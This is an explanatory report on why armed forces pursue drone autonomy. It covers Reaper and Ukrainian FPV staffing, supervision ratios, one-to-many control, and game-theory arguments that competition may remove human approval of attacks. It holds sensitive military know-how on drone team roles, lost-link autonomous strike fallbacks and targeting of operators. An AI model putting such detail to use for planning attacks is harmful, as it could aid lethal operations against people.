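# Reducing Military Personnel Through Autonomy: Why Armed Forces Want to Remove Human Operators from Unmanned Systems

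## How armed drones are crewed

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with nobody on board, controlled by a remote operator or by its own software. Unmanned aircraft, commonly called drones, are the most familiar kind, and the armed ones vary widely in size. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, carries missiles and guided bombs and can fly for up to a day. Soldiers in Ukraine load small quadcopters with explosives and crash them into infantry and vehicles. The US military experimented with remotely piloted aircraft as early as the Second World War, but they became a major part of its air force only in the 2000s, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

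All armed drones need people on the ground, often more than a newcomer would guess. Operators steer, navigate, aim or supervise a drone during a mission. Support personnel are everyone else the drone needs: mechanics, armourers, signallers, analysts, planners and commanders. Armed forces are interested in autonomy, meaning drones that do more of the work by themselves, partly because they want to need fewer of these people.

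### Who does what on a Reaper

A Reaper has a crew of two. According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the pilot is usually an officer and flies the aircraft, while an enlisted sensor operator controls the cameras and other instruments. They sit in a ground control station, which serves as the cockpit. The U.S. Air Force's Reaper manual, *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), makes the pilot in command responsible for the mission plan and for choosing a route and altitude that bring the target into view and avoid threats. The crew has no separate navigator, so the pilot navigates with the help of satellite and inertial positioning units, all of which must be working at take-off.

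The sensor operator also warns the pilot of other air traffic, bad weather or high ground, and calls for another landing attempt if the descent becomes too steep. When the crew fires a weapon, the sensor operator handles the laser. For long stretches of a flight, when the aircraft is above 2,000 feet and outside what the manual classes as critical phases of flight, one qualified pilot is enough and the second seat may be empty.

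A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, works with the two at the controls. Before a flight, an analyst briefs all three on possible targets, local armed groups and the terrain, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, an Air Force account from the years when the service flew 60 patrols at once. Forecasters then check the weather, which affects these aircraft more than it does fighters or airliners. Clausen counts more than 30 Air Force career fields that support the patrols.

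Choosing and approving a target involves people outside the control station. A regional commander has to authorise the mission, and the crew stays in contact with commanders, analysts and lawyers while it flies. The request to attack often comes from troops on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* describes a 23-year-old pilot who had barely sat down when a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs air strikes for ground forces, sent him a formal request for weapons. He fired his first shot less than ten minutes later.

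The aircraft may be on a runway thousands of miles from its pilot, where other people have to handle it. A ground crew arms the weapons by hand. Before they pull the pins, the pilot confirms to them that the parking brake is on and that hands and feet are off the aircraft's controls. When an aircraft returns with weapons still on board, the pilot gives a similar confirmation and makes sure that all switches are safe before a de-arming crew approaches. Every engine start needs a fireguard. The control stations also need their own mechanics. By mid-2026, one squadron of about 120 people, most of them communications and cyber specialists, was looking after Reaper stations around the clock, according to EIN Presswire's *25th ACMS Shifts to 24/7 Combat Support*.

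Analysts at intelligence centres elsewhere, some of them private contractors, watch the drone's video and pass on anything noteworthy to the crew and the wider intelligence network. The military calls this work processing, exploitation and dissemination. Published figures for the staffing of a drone disagree mainly because only some include these analysts.

### One combat line, person by person

The US Air Force staffs its large drones by combat line (formerly "combat air patrol") rather than by individual aircraft. A combat line is enough aircraft and people to keep one aircraft over an area day and night. GAO's definition includes the time spent flying to and from the area. The Air Force flew 33 lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015. In May 2026 a general told the US Senate that the number was 56, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses*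 (2026).

*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* gives the fullest public count of the people in a line. The budget analyst Todd Harrison wrote the brief in 2021 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped pay for it. A typical line of Reapers, or of their predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, has four aircraft and about 108 people. About 49 of them work in the mission control element, usually at a base in the United States, and the other 59 work in the launch and recovery element, at a forward base near the area of operations.

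Drones are flown from two sites partly because control signals sent by satellite are delayed. The satellite is 22,000 miles up, and the round trip takes more than half a second. That delay does not matter much in cruise, but it makes a manual landing unsafe. So a crew at the forward base handles takeoff by direct radio link, hands the aircraft over to the crew in the United States, and takes it back for the landing.

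At any given moment, a crew of one pilot and one sensor operator in mission control flies the aircraft. CSIS counts 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators to keep those two seats filled. The crew ratio, meaning the number of crews needed to keep one line going after allowing for shifts, rest and leave, is therefore 10 to 1.

If every crew could spend 40 hours a week at the controls, a little over four crews would be enough to cover all 168 hours. With ten crews, each averages about 17 hours a week in the seats, or somewhat more allowing for the overlap when a fresh aircraft flies out to relieve another. CSIS attributes the high ratio to limits on how long a crew may fly, rest requirements, and the Air Force's wish to have a pilot and a sensor operator in control of each aircraft at all times. Crews also have to brief, train, attend courses and take leave. They had little time for any of this during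 what GAO calls "constant surge", from 2007 on, and the Air Force did not approve a policy giving Reaper units regular periods away from combat until January 2017. Handovers also take time, because the manual allows only one of the two seats to change hands at once, each after its own briefing.

The forward base adds three pilots and three sensor operators. One pair stands by throughout a mission, which may last 16 hours or longer, in case the aircraft has to land early or a replacement has to take off. The full crew ratio is therefore 13 to 1, or 26 operators for an aircraft with two people at its controls at a time.

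Crew ratios are staffing decisions, and a service can set them badly. According to the Air Force's own guidance, a low ratio harms both combat capability and flight safety. Yet GAO concluded in April 2014 that the Air Force had set its staffing levels without accounting for all the tasks its drone units perform, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. The 2021 ratio of 10 to 1 describes how the Air Force staffed its active-duty units, and a service with different rules on rest could have a different ratio. For the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that flies much higher than the Reaper, CSIS cites a reported ratio of 15 to 1 in mission control alone.

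Operators make up 26 of the 108 people, or about a quarter, and maintainers make up more than half. Maintainers have to be where the aircraft is, so most of the 59 people at the forward base would be there no matter how the Air Force arranged the flying.

### Why the published totals differ

Other figures for the same kind of patrol are much higher. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an Air Force spokesman said one Predator or Reaper patrol took about 170 people and one Global Hawk patrol around 260. The item is undated but describes the Predator as in service, so it probably predates the aircraft's retirement in early 2018. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, a 2015 graphic, lists jobs that add up to 212 people.

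Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether to count analysts. CSIS counts only "direct unit personnel", the people who fly, command and maintain the aircraft. It argues that video analysts should be left out when comparing crewed and uncrewed aircraft, because the same camera would produce as many hours of video to watch on either. The spokesman's Global Hawk figure includes some 160 imagery analysts. Without them it falls to about 100, close to the CSIS count for a Reaper line. He gave no breakdown of his figure of 170 for the Reaper, but if he counted it the same way, as seems likely, analysts probably explain most of the 62-person difference from the CSIS count.

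The Guardian's list supports that reading, since it includes 30 people on full-motion video and 12 on signals intelligence. It also includes more staff in other roles than the other lists do: 77 maintainers, 39 people in leadership and 16 in weapons and tactics. The number of operators is nearly the same, though, at 28 in the Guardian's list and 26 in CSIS's.

| Patrol and source | Date | People | Who is in the count |
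|---|---|---|---|
| Predator or Reaper, CSIS | 2021 | 108 | 26 operators and 82 others in the flying and maintenance units |
| Predator or Reaper, Air & Space Forces Magazine | by early 2018 | about 170 | No breakdown; probably includes analysts |
| One drone patrol, The Guardian | 2015 | 212 | 28 operators, 10 mission coordinators, 42 video and signals analysts, 132 others |
| Global Hawk, Air & Space Forces Magazine | by early 2018 | about 260 | Some 160 imagery analysts and about 100 others |

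Whether to count the analysts depends on the question. CSIS's reason for leaving them out applies when comparing the staffing of a drone with that of the crewed aircraft it replaces. But they belong in the total number of people an air force needs to run a useful patrol, because the video is of no use unless someone watches it.

Crew figures also depend on whether they count people per patrol or per aircraft. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, says that older drones can require up to 150 to 200 people each, but numbers that large fit a whole patrol much better than a single aircraft. The CSIS count gives 27 people for each of the four aircraft in a line.

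The 2021 breakdown appears to be the newest one public, and parts of it are out of date. CSIS noted that year that automatic take-off and landing could remove the need for the six operators at the forward base. The Air Force's 2023 manual describes a gradual introduction, with automatic and conventional launches used side by side. *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that by March 2026 crews could control take-offs and landings by satellite, so missions needed fewer airmen. Completing the change would reduce a line's operators from 26 to 20 but would not affect the number of mechanics.

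The figure of four aircraft per line is also out of date, at least as an average. After losses in the 2026 war with Iran, the Air Force had roughly 135 Reapers for its 56 lines, or about 2.4 per line. Either each line now uses fewer aircraft or the Air Force defines lines differently. It is unclear whether the number of people per line has also fallen, so 108 is best read as a figure for 2021.

### A small attack-drone team in Ukraine

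The drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine are far smaller. Many are FPV ("first-person view") drones, whose pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. The drone carries an explosive charge and usually destroys itself when it hits. One person could in principle fly it alone, but in practice the pilot works with other people. The RUSI commentary describes Ukrainian practice as one operator to one drone, counting only the person with the controller. RSI Europe, a company that trains FPV units, describes a team with three core members.

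The pilot flies the drone but need not be the most experienced soldier present or understand the wider situation. The navigator, normally the team leader, is responsible for that. He watches the drone's video on a separate screen, often next to a second feed from a reconnaissance drone, and talks to the operations centre that supplies the targets. He then guides the pilot to the target with directions such as "behind the building". RSI Europe's analyst Liudvikas Jaškūnas says that the pilot may never see the target. In The Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war*, a co-pilot shouts "over here" as his pilot closes on a Russian soldier in a foxhole.

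The third member, the explosives engineer, mounts the charge and checks that everything is connected. When the crew works from a fixed position, this is often the most dangerous of the three jobs because the engineer has to leave cover.

Some teams need more people. If terrain or distance makes it necessary to relay the radio signal through a second drone, a relay pilot has to keep that drone in the air and its batteries charged for the whole operation. A team that moves around needs a driver. Finding the target takes a separate reconnaissance drone with a crew of two or three, or more if it is a fixed-wing model launched from a catapult.

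That makes five to eight people in total, depending on whether the team needs the relay pilot and the driver. *Stronger together* (2026), an article on drone swarms in *The Economist*, gives a similar figure of up to six people to control and maintain even the smallest drone, unless the drone follows a pre-programmed path. RSI Europe sells training for teams of this kind, which might incline it towards larger ones. It concedes that a team can be smaller, but says that smaller teams work more slowly and make more mistakes.

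These numbers are not directly comparable with the 108, because the Ukrainian team includes only the people present at one time, while the Reaper count covers every shift around the clock. For a fairer comparison, CSIS notes that keeping one Reaper on station takes at least two pilots and two sensor operators at any point in a mission, with one pair in mission control and the other at the forward base. A quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars can need as many operators as this aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan. Small drones therefore save hardly any operators for each drone in the air. They save mostly on maintenance, because few FPV drones last long enough to need it.

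Building the drones takes further labour. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) draws on interviews with soldiers, instructors and volunteers in Kyiv in 2024. One soldier said his unit needed hundreds of FPV drones a week. Soldering each drone takes up to 45 minutes, so two hundred could take 150 hours, nearly a full working week for four people. Civilians do much of this work in their spare time, and their labour is not included in the usual price of about $500 per drone or in any count of a drone team.

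### Controlling a drone and choosing its target

The supervision ratio is the number of unmanned systems that one operator controls at the same time. It differs from the crew ratio, which covers every shift behind a combat line. The Reaper's supervision ratio does not exceed one, since the Air Force assigns a pilot and a sensor operator to each aircraft. The same is true of the Ukrainian teams. Jaškūnas says that until swarm technology matures, "one FPV drone equals one full team", so six drones in the air at once require six teams and someone above them to coordinate.

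One-to-many control means a supervision ratio above one. *Stronger together* reports an early case from September 2025, in which one operator using software from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer controlled a scout drone and two bombers, a ratio of three. One-to-many control does not require a fully autonomous swarm. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that it is not technically hard to give a salvo of drones under one operator some ability to react to threats automatically.

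A second set of terms describes the human role in the decision to attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can start an attack and a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it may have a human on the loop or out of it.

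None of these terms refers to who steers the drone, though people often confuse steering with the decision to fire. The US Army's Gray Eagle, a version of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, and its operator directs it by pointing and clicking instead of with a stick and throttle, but a person can still decide on every shot. In Ukraine, software does most of the flying for drones with Sine Engineering's Pasika system. They find their own way to an area and circle there until the operator, who has identified the targets, tells them to strike. With last-mile autonomy, a person also picks the target, and software then steers the drone through the final seconds or minutes.

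Other systems are harder to classify. Nemyx, a swarming program from the American company Auterion, assigns targets to several drones in order of priority and sends another drone if the first is lost. The operator selects the target, but the software decides which drone attacks it. Software could do more in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, operators piloted the drones remotely, but if the signal lagged or failed, software trained on images of long-range bombers took over and attacked when the camera picture matched its pre-programmed target. People had chosen the airfields and the type of aircraft in advance. But once jamming (radio interference that cuts the link to the operator) or anything else had broken the connection, the software matched a particular bomber to its instructions,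 and nobody could have called that drone back.

Some developers want to automate the search for targets as well. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, lists autonomous take-off and landing, navigation without satellites, and the detection and identification of targets among its next aims. The first two would reduce the pilot's work. The third would take over part of what the navigator and the reconnaissance crew do now, including some of the judgement about whom to attack.

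## The view that one operator should supervise many machines

Factories can increase their output of small drones faster than armies can add people to fly them. Supporters of one-to-many control conclude that an army with one operator per drone will have drones it cannot use. They want software to take over most of the flying so that one person can supervise several drones at once.

Richard Drake makes the fullest case for this view in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary published by RUSI in early 2026. He sees people as the bottleneck. When each drone has its own operator, he argues, every extra drone adds another video feed to watch and more decisions to make, and a mission becomes a set of separate flights that are hard to coordinate. He doubts that NATO countries can recruit and train enough people to operate thousands of drones this way.

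Drake has a commercial interest. RUSI's biography lists him as managing director, since 2023, of Anduril UK, the British arm of an American defence company. According to FlightGlobal, the company's goal is to perfect one-to-many control. Other developers agree with him. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) describes manpower as a bottleneck and presents the company's own drone controller as an answer. Ark Robotics, which is developing software for one person to control thousands of machines, argues in Briefly's *Robotics industry insider says the future is one soldier backed by AI* that manufacturing is easier to scale up than the supply of pilots. All three companies sell a remedy, so their agreement proves little. Officials who buy drones also report shortages, and their reports are stronger evidence.

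### How many drones an army can use

A short formula expresses the argument:

usable drones = the smaller of (drones available) and (supervision ratio × operators)

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 1,000 operators. At a supervision ratio of one drone per operator, it can use only 1,000 drones at once, and buying more would not raise that number. Training another 1,000 operators would raise it to 2,000. Raising the ratio to five instead would let the original 1,000 operators supervise 5,000 drones, and a ratio of ten would let them supervise all 10,000.

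| Supervision ratio | Usable drones with 1,000 operators | Usable drones with 2,000 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Training more operators becomes more valuable as the number of drones each can supervise rises, until there are enough operators for every drone. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 1,000 operators. If each operator can supervise one drone, training another 1,000 operators brings 1,000 more drones into use. If each can supervise five, it brings 5,000 more into use. If each can supervise ten, it adds none, because the first 1,000 operators can already supervise the whole fleet.

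The formula counts only drones in use at the same moment. An FPV pilot with a supervision ratio of 1 can still use up ten single-use drones in a day by launching them one after another. Having more drones in stock than operators therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any are being wasted. The limit matters most when many drones have to fly at once, for instance to defend against a large air raid.

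### Where operators are short

In Ukraine, for example, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said on 20 January 2026 that the country was making about 1,000 interceptor drones a day but did not have enough mobile teams to operate them all, according to Espreso's *Ukraine now producing 1,000 interceptor drones daily* (2026). The interceptors are used against Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. Russia was sending about 350 attack drones a day and wanted to reach 1,000. Zelenskyy expected to need at least two interceptors for each Shahed, so 1,000 Shaheds a day would require at least 2,000 interceptors.

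Supply was also rising quickly. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day* (2026) reports that deliveries averaged nearly 950 a day in December 2025 and exceeded 1,500 a day by early January. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Zelenskyy's 1,000, but both come from a government that had more interceptors than crews. Crews were not the only limit, however. An expert in Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy publicly criticizes air defense* points out that Russia launches Shaheds into cloud, where mobile teams cannot find them without radar.

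The evidence of a surplus of drones is weaker for the front as a whole. Ukraine does not publish its number of drone pilots. In spring 2026, pilots and commanders interviewed for the Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimated it at 25,000 to 40,000, out of about 80,000 people involved in drone operations. Matlack and Gill (2026) expect Ukraine to build seven million drones in 2026, according to *Teaching the humans in the loop*, their June report for LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank. That makes 175 to 280 drones per pilot, or about one every day or two. Pilots who fly one drone at a time could probably use that many.

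Ukraine's more serious problem is that it has fewer people than Russia. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, estimated that Russia's drone troops had grown from 86,000 at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, and expected them to reach 168,000 by the end of the year (the Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). Matlack and Gill cite a Russian plan to train 1.5 million operators by 2030, which is so many more that it presumably includes people outside those units.

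Ukraine cannot match this growth person for person. In *'We don't have infantry'*, Livingstone (2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines because Ukraine is outnumbered. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Ukrainian developers say they are adding autonomy because of the shortage of personnel. Its main example is a unit called Lasar's Group, which puts one pilot in charge of a raid by five bombers.

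The United States has a different shortage, of qualified drone pilots. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part in a Pentagon programme to buy small attack drones, said in September 2026 that the Army had fielded 10,000 of them and was fielding another 30,000. He said in Military Times' *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (2026) that this was enough for every squad, but that the squads did not yet have enough qualified pilots. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026) reports that the winners of the programme's latest competition will receive orders for more drones, from a pool of 60,000.

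Estimates of how many drone operators the American forces train vary by source and date. Trent Emeneker, a former Pentagon official who oversaw drone projects, told Defense Daily that the Army and the Marine Corps were each training "dozens" a year when they needed thousands. His account is consistent with a figure from Andy Yakulis, whose company Vector sells drone training. Yakulis wrote in The Washington Times in June 2026 that the Marine Corps had certified 32 attack-drone operators.

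For the Army, Emeneker's figure is now too low. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that more than 250 soldiers had completed the Army's new course for drone specialists by the end of August, and that the commander in charge expected 770 by the end of the year. Even 770 would be about one specialist for every 50 of the Army's 40,000 small drones. But these specialists concentrate on larger aircraft, so ordinary soldiers will presumably fly most of the small ones.

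The American shortage is weaker evidence for one-to-many control than the Ukrainian one, because the Army has the soldiers and has only begun to train them, and a gap this early in a buying programme may close. But the supply of qualified pilots may not be the only constraint. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reported that the Army was finding a limit to how many unmanned systems a unit could handle.

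The US Air Force was short of drone pilots for years, even after large drones had become a routine part of its work. Countries with long-standing low birth rates, such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, have the further difficulty that fewer young people reach military age.

Training times vary with the drone and with what counts as trained. Drake says training one operator takes three to four weeks, but Ukrainian courses take longer. Instructors at one army centre told the Kyiv Post that a student needs 39 days to qualify on a Mavic, a Chinese commercial quadcopter, 40 to 45 days on a Vampir bomber, and close to two months on FPV drones. In one brigade, a graduate then flies under a veteran's supervision for about three months before he can manage most missions alone. The US Army's specialist course lasts 15 weeks and covers the assembly and repair of many types of drone as well as their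 use. Drake's figure therefore understates the training delay that his argument relies on.

### Other advantages that supporters claim

Drake expects one-to-many control to save lives as well as labour. A small team could run several drones from a protected position, so fewer operators would have to be near the front and the enemy would have fewer radio signals to trace. The remaining teams could spread out and move often.

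This advantage is important because Ukrainian and Russian forces both make a deliberate effort to kill drone operators. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that his forces were creating units that hunt only drone operators (Mazur and Lanchukovska, *The Defense Forces are creating units that hunt only drone operators*). Russia's elite drone organisation, Rubicon, similarly hunts Ukrainian operators.

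However, relays and long-range links can also move an operator back from the front, even if he flies only one drone. Having each operator supervise more drones puts fewer people at risk, but makes each of them a more valuable target. If an operator with ten drones dies and nobody can take over, the mission loses all ten.

A second advantage is coordination. Drake writes that a group of drones under one operator could divide up an attack, with one finding the target, another confirming it, a third striking, and a fourth jamming the defences or acting as a decoy. A Ukrainian attack now often needs a reconnaissance crew, an FPV team and an operations centre to talk to one another. Software that shares information among the drones could remove some of those conversations and the delays and misunderstandings they cause.

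Supporters also hope to reduce retraining. Drake cites an estimate by his fellow RUSI contributors Justin Bronk and Jack Watling that a drone's software, sensors and radios need updates every six to twelve weeks to stay ahead of enemy countermeasures. Under one-to-one control, thousands of pilots may have to learn something new with each update. If software flies the drone, an update could change how the drone avoids jamming without changing the operator's commands.

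Experience at Lasar's Group suggests that this saving may be small. In LB.ua's *Що змінилося для пілотів БпЛА за чотири роки війни* (2026), an interview in Ukrainian, the unit's head of training, call sign Phoenix, says that the unit had one aircraft with one communications system in 2022 and 2023. It now has four or five models with different systems, and explaining the differences adds a couple of hours to the course. But Phoenix also says that pilots who have flown one aircraft from one place for two years often struggle with another, and that he would rather teach a motivated beginner. New radios seem easy to learn, though a change of aircraft or conditions can still require substantial retraining.

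### Why supporters say a person stays in control

Under Drake's proposal, the operator gives a group of drones instructions such as "orbit and search this area" and sets limits on what they may do. Software handles routine navigation and keeps the drones from colliding. The drones do not choose their own targets; the operator authorises each attack and can give the group a new task at any time.

A system used in Ukraine divides the work in a similar way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) explains that the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates a route for every drone. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a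 month, but these drones carried cargo, so nobody had to decide whether to attack.

Supporters see one-to-many control as an alternative to autonomous weapons, although some observers expect military competition to push armies into adopting autonomous weapons anyway. Supporters also think it keeps people where they are most useful. Steering a drone across ten kilometres of fields takes attention but little moral judgement, far less than choosing whom to kill. If software does the steering, the operator should have more attention left for choosing targets, at least while the number of drones is small.

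How much control the operator keeps depends on what he authorises. Drake's examples of instructions include "strike there". If "there" means a particular vehicle on the operator's screen, a person has chosen the target. If it means a stretch of road, the software chooses which vehicle to hit, and the weapon is autonomous in the usual sense, even though a person gave the order. Drake's requirement that the operator authorise each engagement suggests the first reading, but he does not say in his commentary how much the operator must see or know before approving.

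### Whether better training would be enough

Critics of one-to-many control argue that armies should train more and better pilots instead. The critics' best-known figure comes from Matlack and Gill, who estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. If they are right, replacing much of the pilot's work with software puts most of the drone's value at risk.

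There is little evidence for the estimate. Matlack and Gill, who interviewed people in Ukraine in the third quarter of 2025, say that the figure came up often, but they cite only one interviewee for it, a representative of a drone manufacturer. They present no mission records. A manufacturer has a reason to stress the pilot's part when its drones miss. The general point is more plausible than the number. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* reports that experienced Ukrainian drone operators did better than their American counterparts in an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026, and attributes this to skills that training in the United States cannot reproduce.

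Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, it does not prove that training more pilots is the better option. If skill matters that much, good pilots are an army's scarcest resource, and it should want each of them to direct as many drones as possible. Matlack and Gill also report that the average recruit has few technical skills, so a thousand new pilots would probably achieve less than the thousand an army already has.

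The comparison depends on how much worse a drone performs when its operator is supervising others. Suppose 1,000 pilots fly one drone each and half the drones hit their targets, for 500 hits. At a supervision ratio of 5, the same people would send 5,000 drones, and only one in ten would need to hit to match that total. Software can therefore be far less accurate than a good pilot and still produce as many hits, provided that the army can afford five times as many drones.

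Yakulis doubts that it can. He argues that each layer of autonomy makes a drone more expensive, and that commanders hesitate to lose an expensive drone. He would rather put skilled pilots in charge of simple machines. His company would profit from that choice, as Drake's would from the opposite one, but the trade-off is real. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion on more than 340,000 attack drones, or about $3,200 each. If autonomy added $1,000 to the price of each drone, the Pentagon could buy almost a quarter fewer with the same money.

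The technology also limits how soon autonomy could replace training. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in August that drone autonomy was improving but still needed significant pilot involvement. Yakulis accepts that autonomy will eventually lighten the operator's work, so his disagreement with Drake is partly about timing.

Large-scale training is feasible, at least in the classroom. The example army would need 9,000 more operators to use all its drones with one operator per drone. The Ukrainian army centre teaches about ten students per instructor, and its FPV course takes close to two months, so one instructor could teach about 60 pilots a year and 150 instructors could teach all 9,000. Cost need not be an obstacle either, since one foreign manufacturer charges about €30,000 to train four surveillance drone pilots, according to Matlack and Gill.

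Supervised flying would take longer. If each of the original 1,000 operators took one trainee at a time for three months, the army would need more than two years to train all 9,000, or somewhat less if new pilots soon began to teach others. Experienced pilots who teach are also less available to fight. Yakulis makes the same point about the sergeants whom the American forces take from their units to work as instructors.

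More training could close much of the gap for an army that has people to spare, as the US Army probably does. Ukraine would have to take the 9,000 from an army that is already short of infantry, and training would not fix that shortage.

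## The view that military competition will remove the operator

Supporters of one-to-many control expect people to keep approving attacks while software flies the drones. Others argue that this arrangement is temporary, because the same competition that pushes an army from one drone per operator to ten will later push it to stop requiring human approval for each attack, even if no government wants that. People would still launch the drones and decide where to send them.

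Altmann and Sauer (2017) made an early and detailed case for this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They predicted that if one leading state fielded autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against such weapons. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, extend the reasoning from weapons to command in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. All five authors predict the outcome in order to prevent it, Altmann and Sauer through a treaty banning autonomous weapons and Hendrycks and colleagues through cooperation between rivals.

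### From ten drones per operator to none

Suppose two rival armies each have 1,000 operators and 10,000 drones, like the army in the earlier example. One adopts software that raises its supervision ratio from one to ten, so it can send all 10,000 drones against its rival's 1,000. The rival cannot train another 9,000 operators in time, so it adopts similar software.

This restores the balance but changes the operators' work. An operator with one drone can watch it constantly, while an operator with ten has an average of six seconds per minute for each. That hardly matters while the drones are flying to the area, but it matters a great deal when several find targets at once. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to look at a picture and decide whether to attack. If all ten drones find a target in the same minute, the operator can deal with only four in that time. The other six have to circle,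 using up their batteries and perhaps losing sight of a moving vehicle. Approval is then the slowest step, and sending more drones no longer produces more attacks.

The army could add operators, but it bought the software because it had too few. Instead, it may allow drones to attack without approval in special cases. One such case is a lost link, because a drone that needs its operator for everything is useless once the enemy jams the link. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb drones already had a fallback of this kind.

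Another is a mass attack that arrives faster than people can respond. Navies accepted automatic fire for this purpose decades ago. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that air and missile defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. He explained that the crew of an American warship switches the mode on, and the system then finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself.

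The exception can then become routine without anyone deciding that it should. Drones will use the lost-link mode every day if the enemy jams every day, and most attacks will be mass attacks if both sides send drones by the thousand. Crews also have a reason to switch the mode on early if they notice that drones hit more targets without waiting for approval. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a similar fictional story, in which military leaders insist for years on a human in the loop but gradually phase out human control because they fear a surprise attack.

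Altmann and Sauer's argument for the same outcome rests mainly on speed. Remote control involves a delay between command and response, and the operator also needs time to think. A drone without these delays should beat a remotely controlled one, so even armies with plenty of operators would feel pressure to remove them. Altmann and Sauer mention a reduced need for personnel, but only as a benefit that proponents claim. Hendrycks and colleagues give staffing more weight. They write that the need for operators limits how many remote-controlled weapons an army can use, and that autonomous weapons could avoid both this limit and jamming.

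Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged this pressure in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

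### Keeping or removing operators as a game

A simple game shows why two states might both remove their operators even though both would be better off keeping them. Each state chooses without knowing the other's choice. The scores below are illustrative, with state A's first and state B's second, and higher is better.

| | B keeps operators | B removes operators |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps operators | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
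| A removes operators | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its operators, A scores 3 by keeping its own and 4 by removing them. If B removes its operators, A scores 1 by keeping its own and 2 by removing them. A therefore gains a point by removing its operators whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both remove their operators and score 2 each, when they could have scored 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a state that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

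The score is lower when both remove their operators because two automated forces could start or widen a war by accident. Altmann and Sauer note that the United States and the Soviet Union received several false warnings of nuclear attack, one of them caused by sunlight reflected off clouds. People had time to check the warnings, and they held back. Drone swarms facing each other at close range might have to react within a split second, which leaves no time to find out that a warning is false. Altmann and Sauer compare this danger with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. No authority can halt fighting between two states the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

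A state also takes risks if it removes its operators and its rival does not. Its drones may attack its own troops, or start a fight that nobody ordered. Suppose these risks reduce the score for removing operators alone from 4 to 2.5, and the other scores stay the same. If B keeps its operators, A now does better by keeping its own, scoring 3 instead of 2.5. If B removes them, A still does better by removing its own, scoring 2 instead of 1. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual removal is also stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

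The amount of trust needed follows from the scores. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will keep its operators:

- A's average score for keeping is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- A's average score for removing is 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Keeping the operator is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so each state must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will keep its operator too. Fear of accidents is therefore not enough to produce restraint between rivals who distrust each other. The story by Hendrycks and colleagues fits this version of the game. Its leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

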